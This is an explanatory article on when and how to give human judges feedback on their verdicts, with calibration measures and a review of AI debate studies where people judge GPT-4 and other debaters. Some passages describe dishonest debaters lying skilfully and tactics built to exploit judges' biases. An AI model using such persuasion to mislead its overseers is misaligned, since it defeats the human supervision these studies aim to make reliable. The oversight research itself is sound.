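# When to tell human judges whether they were right: feedback, bonuses and calibration in human evaluation

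## Confidence, calibration and the three moments for feedback

In human evaluation, people judge material and researchers treat their verdicts as data. The judges may compare two answers to a question, decide which side of a debate is right, or estimate the probability of a future event. Many studies also ask them how sure they are and pay a bonus for good performance. Designers have to choose when to tell judges how they did, because someone who learns that her last verdict was wrong may judge the next case differently. Some designers want that change, while for others it spoils the measurement.

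Suppose a judge reads a debate about a short story she has not read. Two debaters who have read it defend different answers to a question about the plot. She picks answer A, says she is 90% confident, and will earn a $2 bonus if A is correct. The researchers already know the correct answer, so they can show it to her right after she answers, at the end of her session, or in an email after the whole study has closed. They can also tell her she earned the bonus on one day and pay it on another.

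The debate is one *item*, which is a question, text, debate or forecast for a judge to assess. A *round* is a block of items that ends with a break or a summary. The 90% is her *confidence*, the probability she gives that her answer is correct.

### Why evaluators ask for confidence

Two judges who each get 70% of items right can differ a lot in how useful they are. Suppose one is nearly always right when she says she is 95% confident, and right little more than half the time when she says 55%. Whoever uses her verdicts can act on the 95% ones and send the 55% ones to an expert. If the other judge is right 70% of the time whatever confidence she states, her stated confidence doesn't help anyone choose which verdicts to check. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, draws the same contrast between two equally accurate forecasters and prefers the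 one who is right more often when confident.

Acting on judgments made with 95% confidence also assumes that close to 95% of them are correct. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), which reviewed the early research for the US Department of Defense, warned that even the best decision analysis may be faulty if it uses inaccurate probabilities.

### The measures

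Suppose a judge answers $N$ items. Let $r_i$ be her confidence on item $i$, and let $x_i$ be 1 if her answer was correct and 0 if not. Then $\bar r$ is her mean confidence and $\bar x$ is the share she got right.

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. It is perfect when

$$P(x = 1 \mid r = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c,$$

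so that, over the long run, 80% of the answers she gives at 80% are right. No single answer can settle the matter. As Lichtenstein and colleagues point out, a person who assigns 0.7 to one proposition that turns out false has not shown bad calibration. A person who assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions, of which 25 are true, certainly has. To draw a calibration curve, a researcher sorts many answers into groups by stated confidence (everything from 60% to 69%, say), computes the share correct in each group, and plots that share against the group's mean confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal.

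A positive value of $\bar r - \bar x$ is *overconfidence*, and a negative value is underconfidence. The difference is easy to compute, but errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a judge who is very overconfident at the top of the scale and very underconfident at the bottom can score zero.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) avoids that cancellation. The measure is common in machine learning, where researchers apply it to the confidence of models, but the arithmetic works equally well for people. With the answers sorted into bins by confidence, $n_t$ of them in bin $t$,

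$$\text{ECE} = \sum_t \frac{n_t}{N}\,\lvert \bar x_t - \bar r_t \rvert ,$$

where $\bar x_t$ is the share correct in the bin and $\bar r_t$ the mean confidence. The classical version cuts the scale from 0 to 1 into equal-width bins, usually 15 according to *Beyond ECE* (2026). That is a lot of bins for a person who has judged 40 debates, and a judge choosing between two answers should never go below 50%, so about half of them stay empty. The number of bins can change the result, too. Pavlovic's *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes the trade-off: few bins bias the estimate, while many bins leave a handful of answers in each and make it noisy. ECE also drops the sign, so it cannot tell an overconfident judge from an underconfident one.

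*Resolution* is how well confidence separates a judge's correct answers from her wrong ones. Some authors call it discrimination or metacognitive sensitivity. One common formula is

$$\text{Resolution} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t(\bar x_t - \bar x)^2 ,$$

which is large when the share correct at each confidence level lies far from the overall share. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, borrow an example from Liberman and Tversky to show that resolution and calibration can come apart. A doctor who gives every newborn a 50% chance of being male is perfectly calibrated, since about half of them are. Her forecasts have no resolution at all.

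The *Brier score* takes in all of this at once. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (r_i - x_i)^2 ,$$

and lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. He summed the squared error over both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the result and gives a range from 0 to 2, so anyone comparing published Brier scores should check which version the authors used.

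The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the judge put on whatever turned out to be true. It is $\log r$ if her answer was right and $\log(1-r)$ if it was wrong. Higher is better, and zero is perfect, but there is no lower limit. A judge who says 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity, and no number of later correct answers can raise her average. For this reason, Greenberg wants a lower limit on the points in a training program.

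### Ten answers at 90%

Suppose a judge assesses ten debates, states 90% confidence each time, and gets seven right. Her mean confidence is 90% and her share correct is 70%, so she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Each right answer adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ to her Brier total and each wrong one adds $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$. Her total is $7(0.01) + 3(0.81) = 2.50$, so her mean Brier score is 0.25.

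If she had given the same ten answers but said 70% each time, each right answer would have added 0.09 and each wrong one 0.49, for a mean of 0.21. With seven of the ten right, her calibration would have improved from poor to perfect, but she would have been no better at telling which debater was correct.

A split of the Brier score due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, which Lichtenstein and colleagues set out, makes the bookkeeping explicit. When all the answers in a group share one stated confidence $r_t$,

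$$\text{Brier} = \bar x(1-\bar x) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t(r_t-\bar x_t)^2 - \text{Resolution}.$$

The quantity $\bar x(1-\bar x)$ depends only on how many answers were right, and the review suggests calling it "knowledge". The sum measures miscalibration. For the judge at 90%, knowledge contributes $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, miscalibration contributes $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and resolution is zero because she never varied her confidence. If she had always said 70% instead, miscalibration would be zero and the other two terms would be unchanged.

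To score below 0.21 without getting more answers right, she would need resolution. Suppose she judges twenty debates. She says 90% on ten of them and gets nine right, and says 50% on the other ten and gets five right. Her accuracy is still 70%, or fourteen out of twenty. The table compares these cases and adds a judge who says 50% on every debate. Logarithms are to base 2.

| Stated confidence | Share correct | Mean confidence minus share correct | ECE | Brier | Mean log score |
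|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every item | 70% | +20 points | 0.20 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| 50% on every item | 70% | −20 points | 0.20 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| 70% on every item | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | −0.88 |
| 90% on half, 50% on half | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.73 |

The judge at 90% did no better on the Brier score than if she had said 50% every time, and she did worse on the logarithmic score. The judge who says 70% for everything has a perfect ECE of zero, the same as the judge who knows which of her answers are likely to be wrong. Pavlovic gives a similar example of a classifier that labels every picture "cat" with 70% confidence. Its ECE is zero because 70% of the pictures in the set are cats.

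Ten items also give little evidence of a judge's calibration. A judge who is right nine times in ten when 90% confident will still get seven or fewer out of ten about 7% of the time by chance. A designer who wants to tell judges about their calibration has to wait until there are enough answers to estimate it reliably.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honest reports

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score, and a study can base its payments on that score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected score by reporting her true belief, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower expected score. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), such rules became a principled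 way to assess probability forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology during the 1970s.

Honesty pays because exaggeration wins a little when the judge is right and loses a lot when she is wrong. Suppose she privately thinks answer A has a 70% chance. If she says 90% instead, her Brier penalty falls from 0.09 to 0.01 when A is right, a gain of 0.08 that she expects seven times in ten. When A is wrong the penalty climbs from 0.49 to 0.81, a loss of 0.32 that she expects three times in ten. On average the exaggeration costs her 0.04. Saying 50% would cost her the same. In general, a judge who believes $q$ and reports $r$ expects a penalty of

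$$q(1-q) + (r-q)^2 ,$$

and only $r = q$ makes the squared part vanish.

The $2 bonus for a correct answer does not have this property, because it pays the same whether she said 51% or 99%. Gneiting and Raftery class this kind of all-or-nothing reward as proper but not strictly proper, meaning she has no reason to misstate her confidence or to report it carefully. Paying her in proportion to the probability she put on the correct answer would be worse, because even if her belief is 70%, she maximizes her expected pay by reporting 100%. ECE would also be a bad basis for pay, since a judge can bring it close to zero by stating her usual success rate on every item.

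A strictly proper scoring rule encourages honest reports from a judge who cares only about her expected score, though people paid in money may still distort theirs. But honest reports can be miscalibrated. A judge who honestly reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.25. To improve it, she has to learn that her 90% is too high.

### Three kinds of feedback, three moments

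With *outcome feedback*, the judge learns whether an answer was right, or what the right answer was. These are equivalent when an item has two possible answers, but when it has four, a judge who learns only that an answer was wrong still has three candidates left.

*Performance feedback* summarises the judge's own record, such as the share of answers she got right at each confidence level. Onkal and Muradoglu (1995), in *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, distinguish two forms that earlier researchers had used. Scoring-rule feedback gives the forecaster one overall score, such as a mean Brier score. Calibration feedback shows how well her stated probabilities matched what happened. A judge who is told only that she scored 0.25 cannot tell whether overconfidence or ignorance caused the score, but she can see that she was overconfident if she is told "you said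 90% and were right 70% of the time".

*Environmental feedback* is information about the task itself, such as which cues predict the truth. Stone and Opel, who take the distinction between types of feedback from Benson and Önkal, give the example of telling a doctor that high fever is associated with pneumonia. The debate judge might be told, if it were true, that the debater with more direct quotations from the story is usually right.

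Researchers can give judges feedback after each item, after each round, or after the study. Waiting until the end fits with *offline scoring*, where researchers record judgments without showing results and score them after collection ends. The judges may then get their results by email, or not at all. Researchers can also change the schedule partway through a study, for example by showing answers immediately during a training phase, meant to teach the judges, and switching to offline scoring for the measured phase, whose results they report.

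When feedback can be given depends on its kind. Outcome feedback can come as soon as the truth is known, which for a forecast may be months after the judgment. A calibration summary requires many answers from the judge. Environmental feedback requires none, so a designer can give it before the first item. Some systems combine schedules. The training app that Greenberg describes scores each prediction immediately and also lets users look up their average over time and their calibration curve.

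The feedback schedule should also cover bonuses, because a bonus that depends on correctness reveals whether the judge was right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, showed their judges the correct answer after every debate and ranked them by average score, but paid them by the hour regardless of score. If a judge instead receives $2 after each correct answer, a designer who wants to hide correctness has to hold back the bonus too. A total paid at the end of a round reveals less. If the judge said 90% on each of ten items and receives $14, she can work out that seven answers were right and that she was overconfident, but not which three were wrong.

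## Deciding what the evaluation is meant to measure

Whether judges should see the right answers depends on what the researchers want from the evaluation. Some want to know how well people can judge a debate once they have had every chance to learn from their mistakes. Others want to know how well people will judge when nobody has an answer key, because that is when human oversight of an AI system would matter most. Still others only want verdicts to use as labels, for example to train a model.

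Showing judges the correct answer after every item makes sense if researchers want practised judges, but it spoils the result if they want to know how well people judge without seeing the answers. In labelling work it is mostly impossible, because someone who already had all the answers would not pay people to judge the items.

Two debate studies from 2023 and 2024, when GPT-4 and its variants were the strongest debaters available, used opposite feedback schedules for what looks like the same task. Both took their questions from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, and hid the text from the judge. Both also compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

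### Showing the answer to get judges at their best

Michael and colleagues collected their debates at New York University between February and August 2023. Nineteen participants served as both debaters and judges: twelve undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team and one master's student. When a judge ended a debate, she and both debaters saw the correct answer and then filled in a form about how the debate had gone.

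The researchers showed judges the answers for a game-theoretic reason. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own. The hope is that debate will help supervise AI when play is near this equilibrium, with debaters lying as skilfully as they can and judges knowing how to respond. A novice judge's mistake is poor evidence of how debate works there if she would spot the same trick the second time. The researchers could gather only a limited amount of data, so they used feedback to help judges correct their strategy as fast as possible. They acknowledged in the same footnote that a deployed debate system might not be able to give judges this feedback.

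The judge's score was

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t ,$$

where $p$ is the probability that she finally put on the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times she chose to continue the debate. Suppose she is at 90% for answer A and has not yet extended the debate. If she stops, she scores −0.15 if A is correct and −3.32 if it is not. Going up to 99% would improve the good outcome to −0.01 and worsen the bad one to −6.64. A bar graph on her screen showed both possible scores for whatever probabilities she had entered, so she could see what a wrong answer would cost before she committed herself. The penalty of 0.05 gave her a reason to stop once another round seemed unlikely to teach her much. Without it she could have kept the debaters quoting until she had read most of the story. The leaderboard ranked judges by their average on this score.

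Judges reached 84% accuracy in debates between humans and 74% in consultancies with a human expert. The expected calibration error of their final judgments, with bins 10 points wide, was 0.11 in human debate and 0.17 in human consultancy. For a finer picture, the researchers pooled the probabilities judges entered at every turn. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Between 90% and 100%, they were overconfident in every condition, including those where GPT-4 argued. When judges' final confidence in a human debate was at least 95%, they were correct 88% of the time.

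So the judges had the answer after every session, a display of what each mistake would cost and a ranking to climb, and they were still too sure of themselves at the top of the scale. The scores give an idea of how much this hurt them. In human debates the average score was −0.89. A judge with the same 84% accuracy who simply entered 84% every time would have averaged about −0.77, even if she paid the penalty for all 2.7 rounds of a typical debate. In human consultancies the average was −1.24, and a flat 74% would have earned about −1.03. Of course, a judge has to know her success rate before she can state it, but that is one of the things that feedback after every item ought to teach. (Someone who entered 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1, which beats the consultancy average too.)

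The study probably did not get close to equilibrium either. In 33% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped after a single round or right after switching sides, before the debaters could respond to her latest reasoning. In 46% of those same debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. The researchers ran 413 sessions across all conditions, or about 22 per participant if everyone judged equally often. That isn't much practice for a game this complicated, so the 84% is best read as the accuracy of people who were still learning.

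### Hiding the answer to see how judges do without one

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models and recruited thirty judges through the annotation platform Pareto. Twenty-one remained after a training phase and a test. They worked through seven batches of questions over five weeks while the researchers were still iterating, and then received 47 test questions each, to complete over four weeks. The researchers gave the judges no feedback after initial training because they wanted to reduce learning effects.

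To see why learning effects are a problem, suppose a judge sees the answer after every test question and improves from 75% accuracy in the first week to 95% in the fourth. Her overall accuracy of about 85% is well above where she started and well below where she finished. If she also judges more debates than consultancies towards the end, debate will look better than it is, because she judged more of the debates after she had improved. Without feedback, she may still improve with practice, but not by learning from the answers.

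Khan and colleagues also had a non-statistical reason for withholding feedback. They wanted to find out whether non-experts could supervise experts in a future where no ground truth exists, and those supervisors wouldn't be corrected after each verdict. They avoided relying on ground truth quite consistently. They rated the debating models by how often judges sided with them, and they reduced the thirty judges to twenty-one using the judges' agreement with each other and the quality of their written explanations, not the answer key. That makes the selection realistic, but judges who all fall for the same argument also agree perfectly, so a filter based on agreement can keep gullible judges and drop the one who wasn't fooled.

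With this schedule, judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. They stated their confidence on a scale from 5% to 95%, and in debates they were underconfident. The researchers also report lower Brier scores for debate, which they interpret as better calibration. The Brier score alone cannot establish this, because its "knowledge" term depends on accuracy. That term is about 0.11 at 88% accuracy and 0.17 at 78%, so debate would have scored considerably better even if calibration had been identical.

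### Why the two results do not test feedback

The judges who saw every answer were overconfident above 90%, and the judges who saw none during the test were underconfident. The two studies differed in too many other ways for this comparison to support any conclusion about feedback.

In the condition with the best calibration, the New York judges faced human debaters. Many of these judges were experienced competitive debaters, and the judges decided when each debate ended. The Pareto judges faced language models for a fixed three rounds. Any of these differences could change how sure people feel and how often they are right.

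The confidence scales also differed, which matters most where the results seem to conflict. A judge who is right 97% of the time when she feels certain is overconfident by 3 points on a scale that goes up to 100%, but underconfident by 2 on a scale that ends at 95%. The headline measures are not comparable either, since one team reported expected calibration error and the other reported Brier scores.

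Neither study had a group without feedback. Khan and colleagues stopped giving it after initial training, so the comparison is between feedback throughout and feedback only at the start. The findings also conflict less than they seem to, because the judges in the New York human debates were also underconfident at confidence levels below 90%.

To test the effect of feedback, researchers would have to randomly assign judges to see the answers or not, and keep the debates, the scale and the pay the same. Both teams instead set out to compare debate with consultancy, which only requires using the same feedback schedule for both. Even then, the order of the work can matter. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months into data collection, when some judges had already seen the answers to many debates. If that experience had improved their calibration, it should have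 helped them in consultancy, but they did worse there. Practice is therefore an unlikely explanation for debate's advantage, although the mix of participants also changed over those months.

### What judges were told in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies with human judges have mostly moved away from showing answers during measurement, though not all of them make their schedule clear.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people through the online platform Prolific to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptics. A judge said whether a claim was true and how confident she was, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. The researchers describe the interface step by step, from the consent page to the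 judge's written explanation of her final answer, and never mention telling her whether the claim was true. This suggests that the answers were scored offline, but the researchers don't say whether anyone told the judges later, between sessions.

That gap matters because the judges completed many sessions each. They averaged 6.6 consultancies, all before the debates. Of the 68 judges, 51 went on to the debate phase, where they averaged 8.8 sessions. The researchers picked these judges for thoughtful engagement and well-articulated reasoning. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more carefully selected than the consultancy judges, and if they had learned some answers along the way, they would also have had feedback.

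Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. The Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultancy judges would have scored better, at 0.25, by answering 50% every time. Lower accuracy explains only about 0.03 of the gap, so the rest must come from calibration and resolution. Judges were overconfident in both conditions, most of all when their stated confidence was above 80%.

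The size of these errors deserves some caution, because the judges may not have been stating probabilities. Their scale ran from 0 to 100, and Rahman and colleagues classify initial confidence below 40 as "low". With only two possible answers, it makes no sense for a judge to put the probability that her chosen answer is right below 50%. A judge who entered 30 probably meant "not very sure", and a Brier score that treats the 30 as a probability will penalize her for a belief she didn't hold.

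Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did report when they gave feedback. Each of their 369 participants judged a single debate about who was guilty in a short detective story. Before that, everyone judged the same practice debate and immediately received feedback that identified the correct answer and explained how to compare the two sides' evidence. After the main debate, the researchers did not tell participants whether they were right. They had good reason not to, because participants still had to say which side had seemed biased and how much this had affected them. People who have just learned that they accused the wrong suspect may well remember the argument that persuaded them as more manipulative than it seemed at the time.

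A single practice item can show people what the task is, but it can't teach them how confident to be. The participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and earned a $0.50 bonus for picking the real culprit, whatever rating they chose. The 107 people who chose 6 or 7 were right less than half the time. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully with confidence, so the ratings had poor resolution. They don't measure calibration in the strict sense, because a rating of 6 does not correspond to any probability.

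The debates were unusually hard, however. In most of them, one side used a rhetorical tactic, such as needless jargon, that the researchers had designed to exploit a bias, and they kept only versions that had swayed at least one AI judge. Overall, about 52% of participants found the culprit, and on one of the four stories only 29% did. When people can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, their confidence is unlikely to be much higher when they are right. We can't tell from the study whether more feedback would have helped them.

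Confidence was a better guide in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), in which 507 participants judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The researchers then combined these judgments with those from people who had read the debate before a group discussion. Accuracy was 61.3% across all the combined judgments, 74.0% among those with confidence of 75 or higher on a 100-point scale, and 75.0% among those with confidence of 85 or higher.

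The main text describes what participants read and answered in these experiments, but does not report whether they learned the right answer afterwards. This hardly matters because each participant evaluated only one debate, and an answer shown at the end would have come too late to affect their judgment. Carro and colleagues chose this design partly to keep one debate from affecting the judgment of the next, and they contrast it with the repeated sessions of Rahman and colleagues. However, one verdict per person can be used to estimate only the group's calibration, not any individual's. The design also tests only beginners, while people who supervise AI systems for a living would presumably judge hundreds of cases.

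### When the verdicts will serve as labels

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, annotators compare a model's responses, and their preferences are used to train it. Someone collecting this data needs correct verdicts, so whether the annotators learn anything matters only if it improves those verdicts. If she has verified answers for a small share of the items, she can use some of them to train the annotators, but she can't tell them whether they were right on items without verified answers.

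But she can filter the labels by confidence. How well this works varies widely. In the debates where judges read a finished transcript, Khan and colleagues found that discarding judgments below 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and brought accuracy to 94%. In the data from Carro and colleagues, the strictest cut-off kept only 27.6% of judgments, and a quarter of those were still wrong. Filtering the detective story labels the same way would have left a set in which more than half were wrong.

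A designer therefore can't assume that confident labels are good labels. She has to test the filter on items whose answers she knows, without telling the judges which items those are, and score their labels offline. If she revealed the answers during the test, she would be measuring judges who had just been corrected and then applying the result to items where nobody can correct them.

Feedback can also damage labels when the answer key contains errors. Michael and colleagues told their judges to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, and explained how the questions had been created. In 13% of the human debates that judges got wrong, they found that the question rested on a false premise or the marked answer was plainly wrong. A judge in one of those debates may have reasoned well and still been told she was wrong. Such feedback adds some noise to a study of debate,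 but in a labelling project annotators learn from it to reproduce the key's mistakes, which then end up in the training data.

The table lists a schedule for each purpose. The row on labels combines the considerations above, because none of the five studies collected verdicts mainly for use as labels.

| Purpose | Schedule | Price paid | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges at their best | Correct answer after every item, throughout the study | Judges change while the researchers measure them, and the result may not hold where there is no answer key | Michael and colleagues |
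| Trained judges working without an answer key | Feedback in a training phase, then offline scoring | Judges cannot correct their errors during the measured phase, so the result may understate what they could achieve | Khan and colleagues |
| People new to the task | Feedback on a practice item, then one measured item without feedback | Each judge supplies one verdict, which gives no estimate of individual calibration | Liu and colleagues |
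| Labels for later use | Feedback on training items with verified answers, then offline scoring of hidden check items | Verified answers go into training and checking, and the accuracy of all other labels remains an estimate | None of the five |

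## Choosing what to show: the answer, the judge's record or an explanation

All the schedules in the table above include feedback at some point, but they don't specify what it should contain. Researchers could give the judge the answer, her own record or a lesson about the task, such as how to spot a quotation that a debater has cut short.

The answer, the judge's record and an explanation correct different faults, so it makes sense to choose among them before deciding when to show them. If a judge's only problem is that she says 90% when she should say 70%, an explanation of clipped quotations won't make her less overconfident, whether she gets it after every debate or at the end of the day. If she can't tell a clipped quotation from a fair one, a summary of her record may teach her to give lower probabilities, such as 55%, but debaters will still fool her.

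### How to read a calibration table

The table below is the kind of record a judge might receive after 120 debates. The numbers are invented.

| When you said | Number of answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 70% | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 100% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

She should compare the first column with the last. They agree at 50% and 60%, but above that her confidence rises faster than her accuracy. She is right four times in five when she feels certain, so she should say 80% in those cases, and 75% when she would have said 90%.

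Some rows are stronger evidence than others. The 80% row is weak evidence, because a judge who really is right 80% of the time when she says 80% would still get 14 or fewer out of 20 about one time in five. At the 90% level, a judge who really is right 90% of the time would get 15 or fewer only about 4% of the time. The 100% row is the clearest, since a single error shows that the judge should not have been certain.

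If she follows this advice exactly, her miscalibration falls from 0.0125 to zero and her Brier score improves from 0.225 to about 0.213. Her resolution stays at about 0.01, because relabelling a level doesn't change which answers are in it. Merging levels can lower her resolution slightly, for example if she starts saying 70% for everything she used to call 70%, 80% or 90%. To get her Brier score below 0.213, she would have to learn something about debates.

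Stone and Opel call these two abilities calibration expertise and substantive expertise. They suggest that substantive expertise helps people form a judgment, and calibration expertise then helps them translate it into a number. A calibration table helps with this second step.

### Testing a record against a lesson

Stone and Opel tested this separation on 84 psychology students who knew little about art history. For each of 100 slides of artworks, the students saw two possible periods, such as Medieval and Renaissance, and gave the probability that the work came from the later one. Half the slides were easy and half were hard, based on how well an earlier group had done on them. After 45 minutes of training or an unrelated task, everyone judged another 100 slides.

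In the performance feedback group, each student received a graph of her own calibration and a two-to-five-minute talk about it, which emphasized avoiding unjustified extreme probabilities. She had to repeat the main advice, and she kept the graph and her notes for the second test. The environmental feedback group heard a half-hour lecture on the characteristics of each period, took notes and went through a quiz on 20 of the slides they had already judged. A third group got no feedback.

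The table gives each group's averages before and after training. Overconfidence is in percentage points.

| Measure | Own record | Lecture | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Share correct, hard slides | 56.2% → 58.3% | 57.0% → 71.4% | 58.2% → 60.4% |
| Share correct, easy slides | 72.6% → 74.6% | 73.9% → 81.1% | 74.8% → 79.4% |
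| Discrimination, hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Discrimination, easy slides | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |
| Brier score, hard slides | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Students who saw their own record became less overconfident but no better at dating art. They became less overconfident mostly by avoiding the ends of the scale. The other two groups used 0% and 100% more than any other answers, while most of this group's answers lay between 30% and 70%. The points on their calibration graph lay only slightly closer to the diagonal than everyone else's. So they had learned to avoid the answers that were most often badly wrong, which is a cruder lesson than learning how likely they were to be right at each level of certainty. On the easy slides, this left them slightly underconfident, and their overconfidence did not fall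 significantly more than that of the group without feedback.

The lecture taught students a good deal about art, but their confidence grew at least as much as their knowledge. On the easy slides, their mean confidence rose by about 14 points and their accuracy by 7. On the hard slides, overconfidence barely changed. It would normally have shrunk as the lecture made those slides easier, because people tend to be less overconfident on easier questions. Stone and Opel think the students' added confidence was reasonable, because the lecture presented its rules in rather absolute terms and students who had just learned them could not know how often the rules would fail.

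The lecture group was overconfident but still ended with the best Brier score on the hard slides. A designer might therefore prefer the lecture if the only goal is the lowest Brier score, but might not if judges who say they are 90% sure need to be right 90% of the time.

The discrimination figures need a caveat. They measure how well the stated probability separated later works from earlier ones, which is different from knowing which of one's own answers are wrong. Take a student who always says 75% or 25% and is right three times in four. She separates the periods well, but her confidence in her chosen answer is 75% every time, so it has no resolution in the sense used here. If half the works come from the later period, a student like this with accuracy $a$ has a discrimination index of

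$$(a - 0.5)^2 .$$

Raising $a$ from 57.0% to 71.4% would add about 0.04 to the index, and the lecture group's index on the hard slides rose by 0.038. More correct answers could explain the whole gain, so we can't tell whether the lecture also helped students know which of their answers to doubt.

### Making judges use their record

Telling people their resolution is poor doesn't seem to help either. *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared four kinds of feedback on forecasts of football games: outcomes alone, calibration feedback, resolution feedback and covariance feedback. Covariance feedback splits the Brier score differently, separating overconfidence from *slope*, the gap between the average probability given to events that happened and the average given to events that didn't, and from *scatter*, the variation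 in the probabilities that is unrelated to the outcome. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three.

Only calibration feedback clearly helped. It improved calibration and reduced forecasters' tendency to give probabilities that were too high. Both changes came in one step between the second and third sessions. Outcome feedback did very little, and resolution and covariance feedback did little more. That is understandable, because a forecaster who is told that her resolution is low still doesn't know what distinguishes the games she got wrong.

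Another result supports the idea that forecasters were relabelling their certainty. Those who received any kind of performance feedback switched from two-digit probabilities, such as 0.73, to one-digit ones, such as 0.7. Those who received calibration or resolution feedback also used fewer different values. Forecasters could change how they used the scale in these ways without learning anything about football.

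*The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) found that people can see their record and still not change what they do. Participants played a lawyer guessing whether a potential juror thought terminally ill patients should be allowed to end their lives. The jurors were real survey respondents, described by age, political party, drinking, church attendance and attitude to premarital sex. In most conditions participants could also click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction. The equation had been right 77% of the time on the data used to build it.

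In the second experiment, 148 people judged 120 jurors with the right answer given each time, then 60 more without feedback. Between the two blocks, some saw a bar graph comparing their average confidence with their percentage correct, and had to say whether it showed over- or underconfidence. The graph made no difference. Overconfidence on the last 60 jurors was 6 points in the groups that saw it and 7 or 8 in the groups that did not.

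In their third experiment, with 75 students, Sieck and Arkes kept the graph but made it harder to ignore. Working from memory, students entered their average confidence and percentage correct, said whether they were overconfident, and worked out in which direction and by how much they should adjust. They could go back to the graph, but they could not continue until every entry was right. Their overconfidence was 6 points, against 10 in the group without the exercise.

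However, working out how often they were wrong did not lower the students' confidence, which averaged 74% in both groups. It did make them more willing to take help. They consulted the equation for 68% of jurors, compared with 48% in the other group, and were more accurate as a result, at 68% against 64%.

In a separate check where people were not offered an equation, the exercise lowered confidence from 74.6% to 71.1%, with accuracy at about 57%. That is a small correction for people who were overconfident by more than 18 points, and it was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. Sieck and Arkes also did not compare the plain graph and the exercise in the same experiment. People in the second experiment started out less overconfident, so the graph had less overconfidence to correct.

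Both versions of the graph also showed only one average for confidence and one for accuracy, without a row for each confidence level. The judge in the invented table averages 75% confidence and 67% accuracy, so she would see from this graph that she is 8 points overconfident on average. If she lowered her confidence by 8 points on every answer, she would say 92% when certain, which is still 12 points too high, and 42% when guessing between two answers. A table with separate rows avoids this problem if each row contains enough answers.

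Even a good record doesn't reliably make judges calibrated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff succeeded in 1980 with long sessions and individual discussion. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) tested a more scalable version in two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, and found no benefit. *Developing expert political judgment* criticises much of this research for relying on students and training them for as little as 10 or 15 minutes. Stone and Opel's students spent even less time discussing their graphs.

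### When the answer alone is enough

A judge who sees every answer could compile her own calibration table, but she would have to remember what she said each time. In Sieck and Arkes's first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors, and about half of the students learned the true answer after each one. Everyone then judged 60 more jurors without feedback. Among students who had no equation, overconfidence was 13 points for those who had seen the earlier answers and 15 for those who had not, which was not a significant difference.

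Seeing the answers did, however, lower students' estimates of how often they had been right. The researchers later asked students with access to the equation how often they had been right when they agreed with it. Those who had seen answers said 66% on average and the others said 77%, although the two groups had been almost equally confident about individual jurors. Sieck and Arkes suggest that people judging a single case form a persuasive theory, for instance about what a religious person who never drinks must think, but that no such theory interferes when they look back over a whole series. A judge may know that she is right two times in three and still feel 90% sure about the debate in front of her.

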